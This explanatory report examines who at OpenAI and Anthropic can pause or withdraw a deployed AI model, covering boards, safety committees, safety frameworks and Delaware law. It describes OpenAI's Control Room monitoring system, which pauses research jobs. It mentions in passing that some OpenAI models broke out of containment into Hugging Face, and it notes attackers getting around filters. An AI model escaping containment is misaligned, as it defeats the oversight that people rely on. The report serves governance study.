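# Who inside a frontier AI company can pause or withdraw a deployed model

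## What counts as withdrawing a deployed model, and what kinds of authority are involved?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models and mostly offer them as online services. After releasing a model, a company may find a reason to withdraw it, such as a dangerous ability that testing missed or a wave of misuse that its safeguards fail to catch. Someone then has to decide whether to take the model offline, and someone has to carry out that decision. Chief executives, boards, board committees and safety officers all have some authority over this, usually of different kinds.

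A deployed model is one that customers, the public or the company's own staff are already using. Withdrawing it means ending access to it, temporarily or permanently. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* instead defines "withdrawal" as keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market, while "recall" includes disabling a system that customers already have. Taking a live chatbot offline would therefore be closer to a recall under EU law.

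### How a company serves a model, and what it can cut off

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the parameters that represent the strength of connections in a neural network. To offer the model as a service, the company loads copies of the file onto many servers. A user types into an app, or a customer's software sends a request through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. The request identifies the account and the model to be used. The company's systems check the account, often screen the text for forbidden content, and pass the request to a server that holds the weights. That server computes a reply, a step that engineers call inference. A second filter may inspect the reply before it goes to the user, who never has access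 to the weights.

The company can intervene at any of these points by refusing the account, tightening the filter, connecting the model's name to an older file, or no longer answering requests at all.

Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. Downloaded copies run on other people's machines, so they keep working even if the developer shuts down its own hosted service for the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after release (monitor use, limit request rates, revoke access, update safeguards, discontinue the model) and notes that the developer loses all of these controls over each downloaded copy. Whoever holds a copy can remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on without telling anyone. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases one-directional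 because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A repaired version helps only where downstream developers choose to install it. For this reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) strongly emphasizes what developers do before release.

Closed models that run on a partner's servers, such as a cloud provider's, fall in between, because the developer needs the partner's help to stop them. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident-response plan for AI developers, advises companies to handle such arrangements with care and to state in customer contracts that they may restrict a model after launch. Theft is the worst case, because the developer can no more withdraw a stolen copy than a downloaded one.

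### From a tighter filter to permanent withdrawal

A company concerned about a deployed model has options besides leaving it running or shutting it down. O'Brien and colleagues list about twenty measures, which fall roughly into five ordered levels.

| Action | What the company does | What users still have |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter safeguards | Filters more requests and replies, or trains the model to refuse more | The model, with more refusals |
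| Limits on users or functions | Bars some accounts, caps the number of requests, or switches off features such as web browsing | Part of the service |
| Rollback | Replaces the live version with an earlier one | An older model |
| Suspension | Stops all access until it has fixed the problem | Nothing for the time being |
| Permanent withdrawal | Ends access for good, and may destroy the weights | Nothing from that model |

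Companies can combine these measures. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a developer learns that people are using its model to automate political destabilisation and trade-secret theft. It limits prompts per hour for everyone except a pre-approved list of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and removes the limit some months later. In another, attackers find ways around a model's filters faster than the company can patch them. The company considers keeping the model available to its approved customers, but removes all access after realising that the attackers could break into those accounts. Rolling back to an earlier version may not fix the problem, because that version may share the fault, so the paper also allows for withdrawing previous versions.

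The severity of a problem affects who acts on it. In the paper's hypothetical example, a security analyst passes a serious alert to the director of the company's security operations centre, who may take it to the chief information security officer or have permission to call an emergency meeting. Someone with authority to block an abusive account does not necessarily have authority to shut down the whole service. A withdrawal is only partial if the company closes a model to customers while its own researchers keep using it.

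People often also use "pausing" or "halting" for refusing to release a finished model or stopping the training of an unfinished one, but neither decision affects a model already in service. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These frameworks are the companies' published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. METR counted nine with conditions for halting deployment plans and eight with conditions for halting development, but only six with both.

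### Five kinds of power

The power to decide is the power to make the final choice. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety framework, gave all final decisions on deployment to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. A veto is the power to block something that others want to do. For example, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of its nonprofit board, can halt a release that management favours.

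Advisory power is weaker than either, because someone else can reject the advice. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of company leaders, can find a model's safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR quotes allowed the chief executive to accept the remaining risk anyway.

Appointing or removing the person who decides whether to withdraw a model is an indirect form of authority. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the company's board. The Trust can choose directors who are likely to take safety seriously, but this power doesn't let it take a model offline directly.

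Permission to order a withdrawal is separate from the technical ability to carry it out. An engineer on night duty who can redirect traffic away from a model has that ability, with or without permission to use it. A chief executive can give the order but usually depends on other people to execute it. Some firms outside AI deliberately give the same staff both permission and ability. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on the assembly line stop production, and Amazon, where customer-service agents can pull a product from distribution after reports of defects. This is delegated stop authority, meaning that staff have standing permission to stop a system without asking a superior.

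### How boards, committees and chief executives share authority

Delaware company law applies to both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages a corporation's business or directs its management, unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Stockholders elect the directors and can usually remove them. The directors decide, directly or through the bylaws, which officers the company has and what those officers may do. A chief executive who takes a model offline is therefore using authority that comes from the board, even if no director hears of it until afterwards.

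A board can also delegate its powers to a committee of directors. The statute bars committees from a few matters, such as changing the bylaws, but not from deciding how a product is run. So a board could give a safety committee full authority to withdraw a model, or only the authority to review reports. The committee's powers depend on the resolution or charter that created it, and an outsider can tell little about them from its name.

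A board can act quickly. A majority of directors is normally a quorum, a majority of those present can approve a decision, and directors can meet by telephone. Acting without a meeting is harder because every director must consent in writing, so one unreachable director can prevent it. Courts rarely second-guess the board's decision. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law, describes the courts' deference to directors who act loyally and carefully.

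Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are also public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies with a public purpose written into their certificates of incorporation. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance that purpose against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. This lets directors take down a profitable model for the public's sake but hardly compels them to. Members of the public cannot enforce the balancing requirement, and stockholders can sue over it only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

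The first Delaware ruling on PBC directors' duties came on July 29, 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that stockholders had challenged a financing that would raise two investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. The court dismissed the claims, applying a provision that protects a director's balancing decision if the director was informed and disinterested and at least some sensible people would approve the decision. The case did not involve AI, but the same test would presumably protect a board that withdrew a model over safety fears, and also a board that looked at the same evidence and left the model running.

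### Why power over releases may not reach a live model

Suppose a board committee has a veto over releases. It can block a new model by withholding consent. If troubling evidence emerges about a model released six months ago, however, the veto can't stop it, because the model can stay in service without the committee's consent. It will keep answering requests until someone with the power to stop it gives the order and someone else carries it out.

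Requiring several signatures is cautious when a company is deciding whether to release a model, but it makes a suspect model harder to withdraw. If three officers must all agree before the company acts, and each would independently agree in eight cases out of ten, together they approve about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Any one of them can keep a suspect model running by refusing to approve its withdrawal.

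Written commitments mostly concern the decision to release a model rather than its withdrawal afterwards. Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, as METR quotes it, a model that reaches one of the company's danger thresholds goes to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the safety case adequate. That body also reviews material updates to the safety case after launch, but the quoted passages do not describe an order to take the model down. Amazon promises that it "will not deploy" a model whose risks it cannot mitigate. Microsoft promises to "pause development and deployment", which might or might not cover a live model. Anthropic committed explicitly to withdrawal in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, an older edition of its safety framework. If milder measures were not enough, it would "de-deploy" the model and replace it with a less capable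 one. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) also undertake to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary. The European Commission describes that chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers of the most advanced models.

Delay also makes acting more disruptive. Withdrawing a model can break software that customers have built around it and send them to a competitor, whereas refusing a release disappoints customers who never had the product. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that are deeply integrated into other firms' products.

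A company can have software restrict a model automatically when a warning sign crosses a set threshold, so that the model does not keep running unrestricted if nobody acts. If the company also requires fresh approval before a model that has been taken down can return, whoever holds a veto over releases can block its return.

### Four questions for each body

The same four questions apply to every person or body with a claim to authority over a deployed model, because none of the answers can be inferred from a title such as "safety committee" or "responsible officer".

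1. Can it act alone? Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, approval of interim safeguards lay with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, rather than with either one.
2. Can someone else refuse it? A recommendation that the chief executive may decline is advice, however senior the people who make it.
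3. Does its power reach deployed models? A rule about "release" or "launch" may have nothing further to say once the model is out.
4. How soon can it act? An engineer with standing permission might need minutes. A board needs a quorum on the telephone, and before that it needs somebody to tell the directors that there is a problem.

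## Who at OpenAI can take a model offline?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has the clearest authority to withdraw a deployed model, and he can delegate it. Senior staff advise him, and a board can overrule him. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. A contract that OpenAI has not published probably determines whether the committee can also order the withdrawal of a deployed model.

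OpenAI has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for the public benefit corporation (PBC) that runs the business. The Foundation has controlled the PBC since October 2025. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation's board, but almost all the directors sit on both boards.

### The chief executive decides and the Safety Advisory Group advises

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to deploy. It tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It covers only very large-scale harm, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Companies take models offline for much less serious problems, as when OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of excessive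 flattery.

Before a launch, staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) uses the report to judge whether the model has reached one of two danger levels. A model at the "High" level significantly increases existing risks, for instance by helping someone with basic technical training create a known biological threat. One at the "Critical" level brings a new kind of threat, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help. Staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could happen, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones.

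These recommendations all go to "OpenAI Leadership", the framework's name for the chief executive or a designate, who may reject them. Leadership may also decide without the SAG, which has no power to "filibuster". The chief executive can therefore take a model down in an emergency without waiting for the group to meet, but the SAG also can't delay a launch by refusing to finish its review.

The SAG also depends on the chief executive for its membership. Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The SAG has final authority over a few matters, such as whether the framework applies to a model in an ambiguous case, but not over taking a model offline.

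Most of this procedure comes before launch. It can start again for a live model if OpenAI significantly changes the conditions of use in a way that makes the earlier reports outdated, for example by publishing the weights, adding a major feature or letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). OpenAI also promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. The framework does not specify what follows a bad review. Presumably the SAG makes a new recommendation and the chief executive decides on it. The SAG aims to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as the risk allows, so it would probably suggest a tighter filter before suggesting withdrawal.

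Someone also has to carry out the decision, possibly at night. For models at the High level, the framework's security practices include having staff on call around the clock for security incidents, procedures for returning systems to an earlier state, and approval by several people for any change to critical infrastructure. If the approval rule covers the servers that run a live model, an engineer on night duty could not shut them down alone.

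### Urgent cases in 2023 and 2025

The framework has a fast track for rare cases in which a risk of severe harm develops quickly. OpenAI can ask the SAG to process a report urgently, and the SAG's chair should work with Leadership on any immediate response. The fast track has no deadline, and it lets nobody act in the chief executive's place except someone the chief executive has already designated.

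Much of this wording comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a draft dated December 18, 2023, a month after the board dismissed Altman and then agreed to his return. The two versions differ mainly in how much the board can see and how the company prepares for emergencies.

| | December 2023 draft | April 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who can request the fast track | The Preparedness team, which assessed severe risks | OpenAI, with no team specified |
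| What the board receives | Monthly risk reports, and a copy of each case that goes to Leadership, without having to ask | "Visibility into processes", and any reports it asks for |
| Who appoints the SAG | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Practice for emergencies | Safety drills, recommended at least once a year | Continuous testing of safeguards, with drills a lower priority |
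| What the board can do | Reverse a decision or order a different course | The same |

The board's power to reverse decisions is the broadest power in either version. It covers more than releases, so the board could reverse a decision to keep a suspect model running. But directors can only reverse decisions they know about. Under the 2023 draft, the board received the same case file as the chief executive. Under the 2025 version, directors may have to ask for information, which is harder if nobody has told them about the decision.

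The draft said that pausing a deployment or halting development might be necessary, but only as a last resort. In its example of the fast track, which is not very urgent, the Preparedness team discovers a better way of prompting models and forecasts that a model still in training will reach critical cyber risk within six months. The SAG and the chief executive agree, and the board does not overrule them. Neither version gives an example in which customers are already using the dangerous model and the company has hours to respond.

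Safety drills could have filled some of this gap. OpenAI intended them to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies and to test how the company would respond under commercial pressure. It now relies more on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses. Red-teaming can show whether a safeguard works, but not how long it takes to get a decision from the chief executive outside working hours.

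The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). The fast track does not formally depend on whether the team exists, since the 2025 version lets the company as a whole request it, but in practice some group still has to notice the risk and make the request.

Version 2 appears to be the latest edition of the framework. In August 2026 OpenAI promised to "evolve" it, and on September 28 the company was still working on a framework for its newer training safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the framework predates the company's present structure. It refers to a single board of directors, so a reader can't tell whether the power to reverse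 decisions now belongs to the nonprofit's board, the PBC's board or both.

### Who responds when a live model causes trouble

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) published it on May 28 and said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document uses a lower threshold for severe harm: more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident.

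Its section on responsibility assigns duties to companies rather than to people. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's requirements, and OpenAI Ireland Limited with the EU's. The Irish company's directors oversee severe risks for EU purposes. For more on how OpenAI governs deployment, the section refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that leaves final decisions to the chief executive.

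OpenAI also has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which the *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises. OpenAI may learn of an incident through automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or the press. Staff then decide whether it qualifies as a safety incident, rate its severity and notify the appropriate teams. Response teams investigate and, if necessary, "mitigate and contain" the problem. Afterwards they look for longer-term fixes, and the company determines whether it must report the incident to the authorities.

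If anyone below the chief executive has standing permission to suspend a live model, this plan is the most likely place to find it, because containing an incident could well include cutting off access. But the summary does not list the measures a response team may take or name anyone who must approve them. Neither framework names a person with specific authority to suspend a live model.

Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI must record why it considers a model's risks acceptable if the model is subject to the EU AI Act. If a serious incident or a change in the model materially undermines those reasons, the company will carry out a risk assessment and update its report as appropriate. The framework does not add a procedure for withdrawing the model, although companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code undertake to withdraw models where necessary.

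OpenAI has published more about how it stops models in its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), gives the steps. Monitoring models inspect the reasoning and actions of a model in training, and can either raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it until the service returns.

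Control Room covers research rather than customer products. In research, software can pause a job, and staff should do so if they cannot rule out a serious security breach within 30 minutes. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI said that its customer-facing services run on a more centralised architecture and already have the means to take a deployment down. However, OpenAI has not described an equivalent delegated authority to stop the models that its customers use.

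### What the attorneys general obtained for the safety committee

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 with Altman as one of its members. He left that September, when the company made the SSC an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed its safety concerns. The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* describes a role closer to oversight, in which the SSC can see how management reaches decisions, review them and demand reports, but the board holds the power to overrule management.

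The committee gained firmer powers when OpenAI restructured its business. The company had first proposed to free its commercial arm from the nonprofit's control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could contest this because state law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reviewed the plans for a year, and on October 28, 2025, she agreed not to object in return for a set of commitments. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions across the Delaware and California agreements.

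Under the Delaware terms, listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the SSC can require OpenAI to reduce a risk by measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model or AI system, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The terms also give the SSC authority to oversee and review the company's safety practices in development and deployment.

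The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. The SSC's chair must be a director of the nonprofit and cannot sit on the PBC's board. The chair may still attend all of that board's meetings, and receives the same regular information as its members, plus anything they receive about safety and security.

Delaware law normally requires a PBC's directors to balance competing interests, but on questions of safety and security, the directors of OpenAI's PBC may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They therefore should not weigh lost revenue when deciding whether to withdraw a dangerous model. However, OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as safety and security decisions, and management could describe many withdrawals as ordinary product decisions.

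The PBC also agreed to pursue its mission according to the OpenAI Charter. OpenAI promises in the Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. That promise concerns the race to develop new models, so it would not help anyone trying to take a deployed model offline.

Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI also granted the SSC a contractual right to approve, and therefore to veto, the PBC's actions relating to safety and security. The nonprofit's directors defined the committee's authority in a resolution that all of them had to approve in writing. Neither the contract nor the resolution has been published.

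### Does the power to halt a release cover a live model?

"Release" might mean only the moment when a model first becomes available, in which case the SSC's power would end at launch. The wording partly supports this reading. The committee can act even where the risk thresholds "would otherwise permit release", which suggests that the company has not yet decided whether to release the model. The phrase "up to and including" also marks the most drastic measure available. Withdrawing a model already in use is more drastic than that, so the commitment may not allow it.

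There is a good case for reading the power more broadly. The committee oversees deployment as well as development, and deployment continues for as long as a company serves a model. The power to require mitigation measures has no stated end date. It would be odd if the committee could require a tighter filter the day before a launch but not the day after, when real use might show that the filter does not work. It is also fairly natural to say that a model still on offer to new customers is still being released.

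The broader reading seems right for measures short of withdrawal, such as tighter filters, limits on certain users or the removal of a risky feature. It is less certain for full withdrawal, because the attorneys general could easily have added the words "or withdrawing" and did not. But they were trying to protect people from dangerous models, and a power that expired at launch would protect the public poorly.

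The SSC's contractual right to approve actions, like other vetoes, may not let it stop a model that is already live. Connecting the model to the web or offering it to a new group of customers is plainly an action, but leaving it running is harder to describe as one. If the contract lets the SSC revoke an approval it has already given, the SSC can withdraw a live model by revoking the approval for its release.

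A committee without this power could still ask the PBC's board to order the chief executive to withdraw the model. Most of the committee's members appear to sit on that board, but they would need a majority there. The nonprofit's board could also replace the PBC's directors with people willing to give the order. That would work eventually, but the model would probably keep running while the directors argued about it.

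### How the committee has used its powers

The best evidence comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay of models." On many other occasions, he said, the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had ended up delaying the model. He added that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

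The committee evidently has a real role in the release process, and management has gone along with it. But Kolter spoke of requests, and management resisted neither, so his testimony doesn't show what would happen if the chief executive refused one. Not For Private Gain found the testimony encouraging but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee asked for the delays.

A committee can delay a launch by asking a question, because the launch has to wait for its review to finish. But if the SSC asks for more data about a model already in service, customers keep using the model until the data arrives, so management has less reason to hurry.

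### Part-time directors and overlapping boards

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the means to oversee the company properly. Its members are part-time directors. The group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them supervise the PBC, although it has hired people for its charitable grants and general operations. The nonprofit also had not appointed its own chief executive by September 2026. Under the restructuring agreements, the PBC must provide the resources and staff that the nonprofit reasonably needs.

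The shortage of staff matters more after launch than before it. Management must bring the committee evidence before launching a model, but afterwards the committee must find problems itself or rely on someone to report them. Not For Private Gain could not establish, for instance, whether the SSC knew about earlier failures to contain OpenAI's models before some of them broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation into the incident.

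Employees are one possible source of warnings. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety and alignment staff, they wrote an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which addressed both the SSC and the SAG as bodies responsible for safety oversight. They argued that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If that is right, this fear weakens a committee that has no investigators of its own.

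In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Their findings could give the directors a source of information other than management, if the directors see them.

The overlap between the boards makes the SSC less independent. In its September report, Not For Private Gain found that every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. A director who helped approve a product strategy in one role might have to interrupt it in the other. The restructuring agreements require directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their duties to each, which is a fairly mild remedy. The two newest directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are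 prominent OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain raises this as a possible conflict of interest, which would be awkward if the board had to consider withdrawing a model that their companies used.

The overlap has one practical advantage: if the SSC's members conclude that a live model is dangerous, they can make the case to colleagues on the PBC's board, where nearly all of them may also have a vote. The board can act quickly when the directors agree, but the arrangement offers little protection when most of them side with management.

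OpenAI had until late October 2026 to ensure that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, did not sit on the PBC's board. It may have met this requirement in September. Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), announced on September 9 that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the SSC (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). His statement doesn't mention a seat on the PBC's board, and if he stays off that board, he would be the second nonprofit director, after Kolter, who is not on it.

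Christiano's arrival gives the committee more technical knowledge and a member who takes the danger seriously. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he listed slowing development where necessary among the steps developers could take on their own. He was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members and the company's leaders took the problem.

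The PBC must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. As of September 2026 it had not published the first, which was due soon because the restructuring had closed in late October 2025. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose in the report when the SSC had halted or delayed models, what staff and money the committee had, and how OpenAI interpreted "safety and security". It also asked whether the committee's contractual rights would remain in force after OpenAI sold shares to the public, which it was reportedly planning to do in 2027 or sooner.

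### The decisions about Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

Management made two notable decisions to hold back a model in the summer and autumn of 2026. Neither withdrew a deployed model.

On August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause on any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. The company also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent that carries out tasks by itself.

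On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28. At the time of the report, many jobs involving Astra were also waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.

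These limits came closest to a withdrawal, because OpenAI's own staff were already running Astra. But the company stopped only some research jobs, and no customer lost access to anything. Both announcements list "OpenAI" as the author, and neither identifies a decision-maker or mentions the SSC. Under the Preparedness Framework, the decision belonged to Altman or his designate, with advice from the SAG.

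OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that Astra had become the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cyber abilities. OpenAI released the model two days later. Under the framework, it was supposed to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

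Not For Private Gain objected before the release that OpenAI was improvising its protections for Astra instead of using standards it had already set. The company had at least slowed its research, at considerable cost, while it built those protections. But the objection bears on who controlled the release because, with no Critical standard written in advance, whoever judged the new safeguards sufficient also had to decide what "sufficient" meant. The SSC probably examined Astra before its release, given Kolter's testimony about final reviews, but under the framework the final decision still belonged to the chief executive.

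On September 28, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman or a designate could have done this under the Preparedness Framework, and the SSC could have required it under the Delaware commitments, so it is unclear from the cancellation alone who made the decision. The decision was about whether to release a model that customers had never used, and they kept the version of Astra they already had.

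## Who at Anthropic can take a model offline?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) jointly decide whether the company's models are safe enough to keep in service, whereas OpenAI gives this authority to its chief executive alone. Anthropic's board can overrule them, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of the board. However, Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) does not require any of them to withdraw a dangerous model. An earlier version did, but Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

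### Two signatures

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8 and appears to be the latest edition. It covers only catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Withdrawing a model for a lesser fault, such as flattering its users, would be an ordinary management decision.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers every publicly available model, and any internal model that poses much greater risks of certain kinds than models in earlier reports. Those internal models include, at a minimum, any that do large-scale research without human help. OpenAI mostly reviews models before launch, whereas Anthropic has to explain in each Risk Report why the benefits of models already in service justify their risks.

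Anthropic's experts draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and outsiders usually comment too. The report and comments then go to the chief executive and the RSO, who make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting deployment or development plans. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the LTBT, so directors and trustees normally learn of a decision after it is made. Anthropic's directors and trustees receive these papers without having to ask, which may not be true of OpenAI's directors.

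The RSO also approves individual development and deployment decisions and checks that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy. The RSO proposes changes to the policy, rules on unclear wording, receives staff reports of possible violations, and makes sure the people carrying out the policy have enough resources.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, became RSO in October 2024, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. He succeeded another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. Kaplan was still chief science officer when the company's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). He is presumably still RSO, although version 3.4 of the policy describes the post without naming its holder.

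Kaplan is senior enough to argue with Amodei, but he isn't a disinterested check on him. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, each stake is worth roughly $20 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but Kaplan and Amodei would each still have billions of dollars that depend on the company's success.

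The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. A deadlock would presumably hold up a new model's release but leave a live model in service.

Amodei could probably settle such a dispute in favour of caution. As chief executive, he manages the company under authority from the board, and the policy does not forbid him to withdraw a model without Kaplan's agreement. Kaplan, as RSO, can withhold approval from a deployment decision, but the policy does not let him order a withdrawal that Amodei opposes, so he would have to persuade the directors instead.

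### When the board and the Trust must both approve

The two executives cannot decide alone when what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to "move forward". Both the board and the LTBT must then explicitly approve the Risk Report. Suppose a live model could help a small team build a biological weapon, and a rival sells an equally capable model with weaker filters. Under marginal risk analysis, Anthropic might argue that withdrawing its own model would barely reduce the danger, because the team would switch to the rival's.

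In these cases, Anthropic's report must also compare the company's models and safeguards with those of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must describe what the company has done to warn the public and press for regulation. Anthropic must also set out the benefits, if any, of advancing the frontier or continuing to maintain its existing models.

That reference to existing models suggests that the approval rule covers live models as well as new ones. But the policy doesn't explain what would happen if the board or the Trust refused. On a strict reading, Anthropic would have lost its justification for running the model, so it would have to withdraw the model or add enough safeguards that it no longer needed the argument about competitors. On a looser reading, "moving forward" means taking a new step, and leaving a model in service doesn't count. The strict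 reading fits the purpose of Risk Reports better, since Anthropic writes them partly to explain whether deployment should continue. Even so, a refusal comes with no deadline and no automatic shutdown, so someone would still have to order the shutdown.

The executives also have a good deal of control over whether the rule applies. They sign off on the assessment, and the RSO makes judgment calls about what the policy means. If they conclude, even through an honest mistake, that the model's risk is low in absolute terms, they don't need the argument about competitors, and their two signatures are enough.

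As a partial remedy, the Trust has been able since April 2026 to request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there. They get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. An outside opinion could therefore take about five weeks, during which the model would normally stay in service. Anthropic eventually wants these reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

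The reporting schedule can add a much longer delay. A Risk Report may describe Anthropic's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. If a report published on July 1 had a cut-off date of June 1, a serious problem that a tester found in a live model on June 2 might not appear in a Risk Report until January 1, almost seven months later. Anthropic publishes extra analyses between reports only when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal one poses much greater risks, so new evidence about a model that customers already use does not require one.

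Amodei and Kaplan could act the same afternoon, without waiting for the next report. The schedule matters more for the directors and trustees, whose main regular source of evidence is the reporting process.

### The commitment that Anthropic removed

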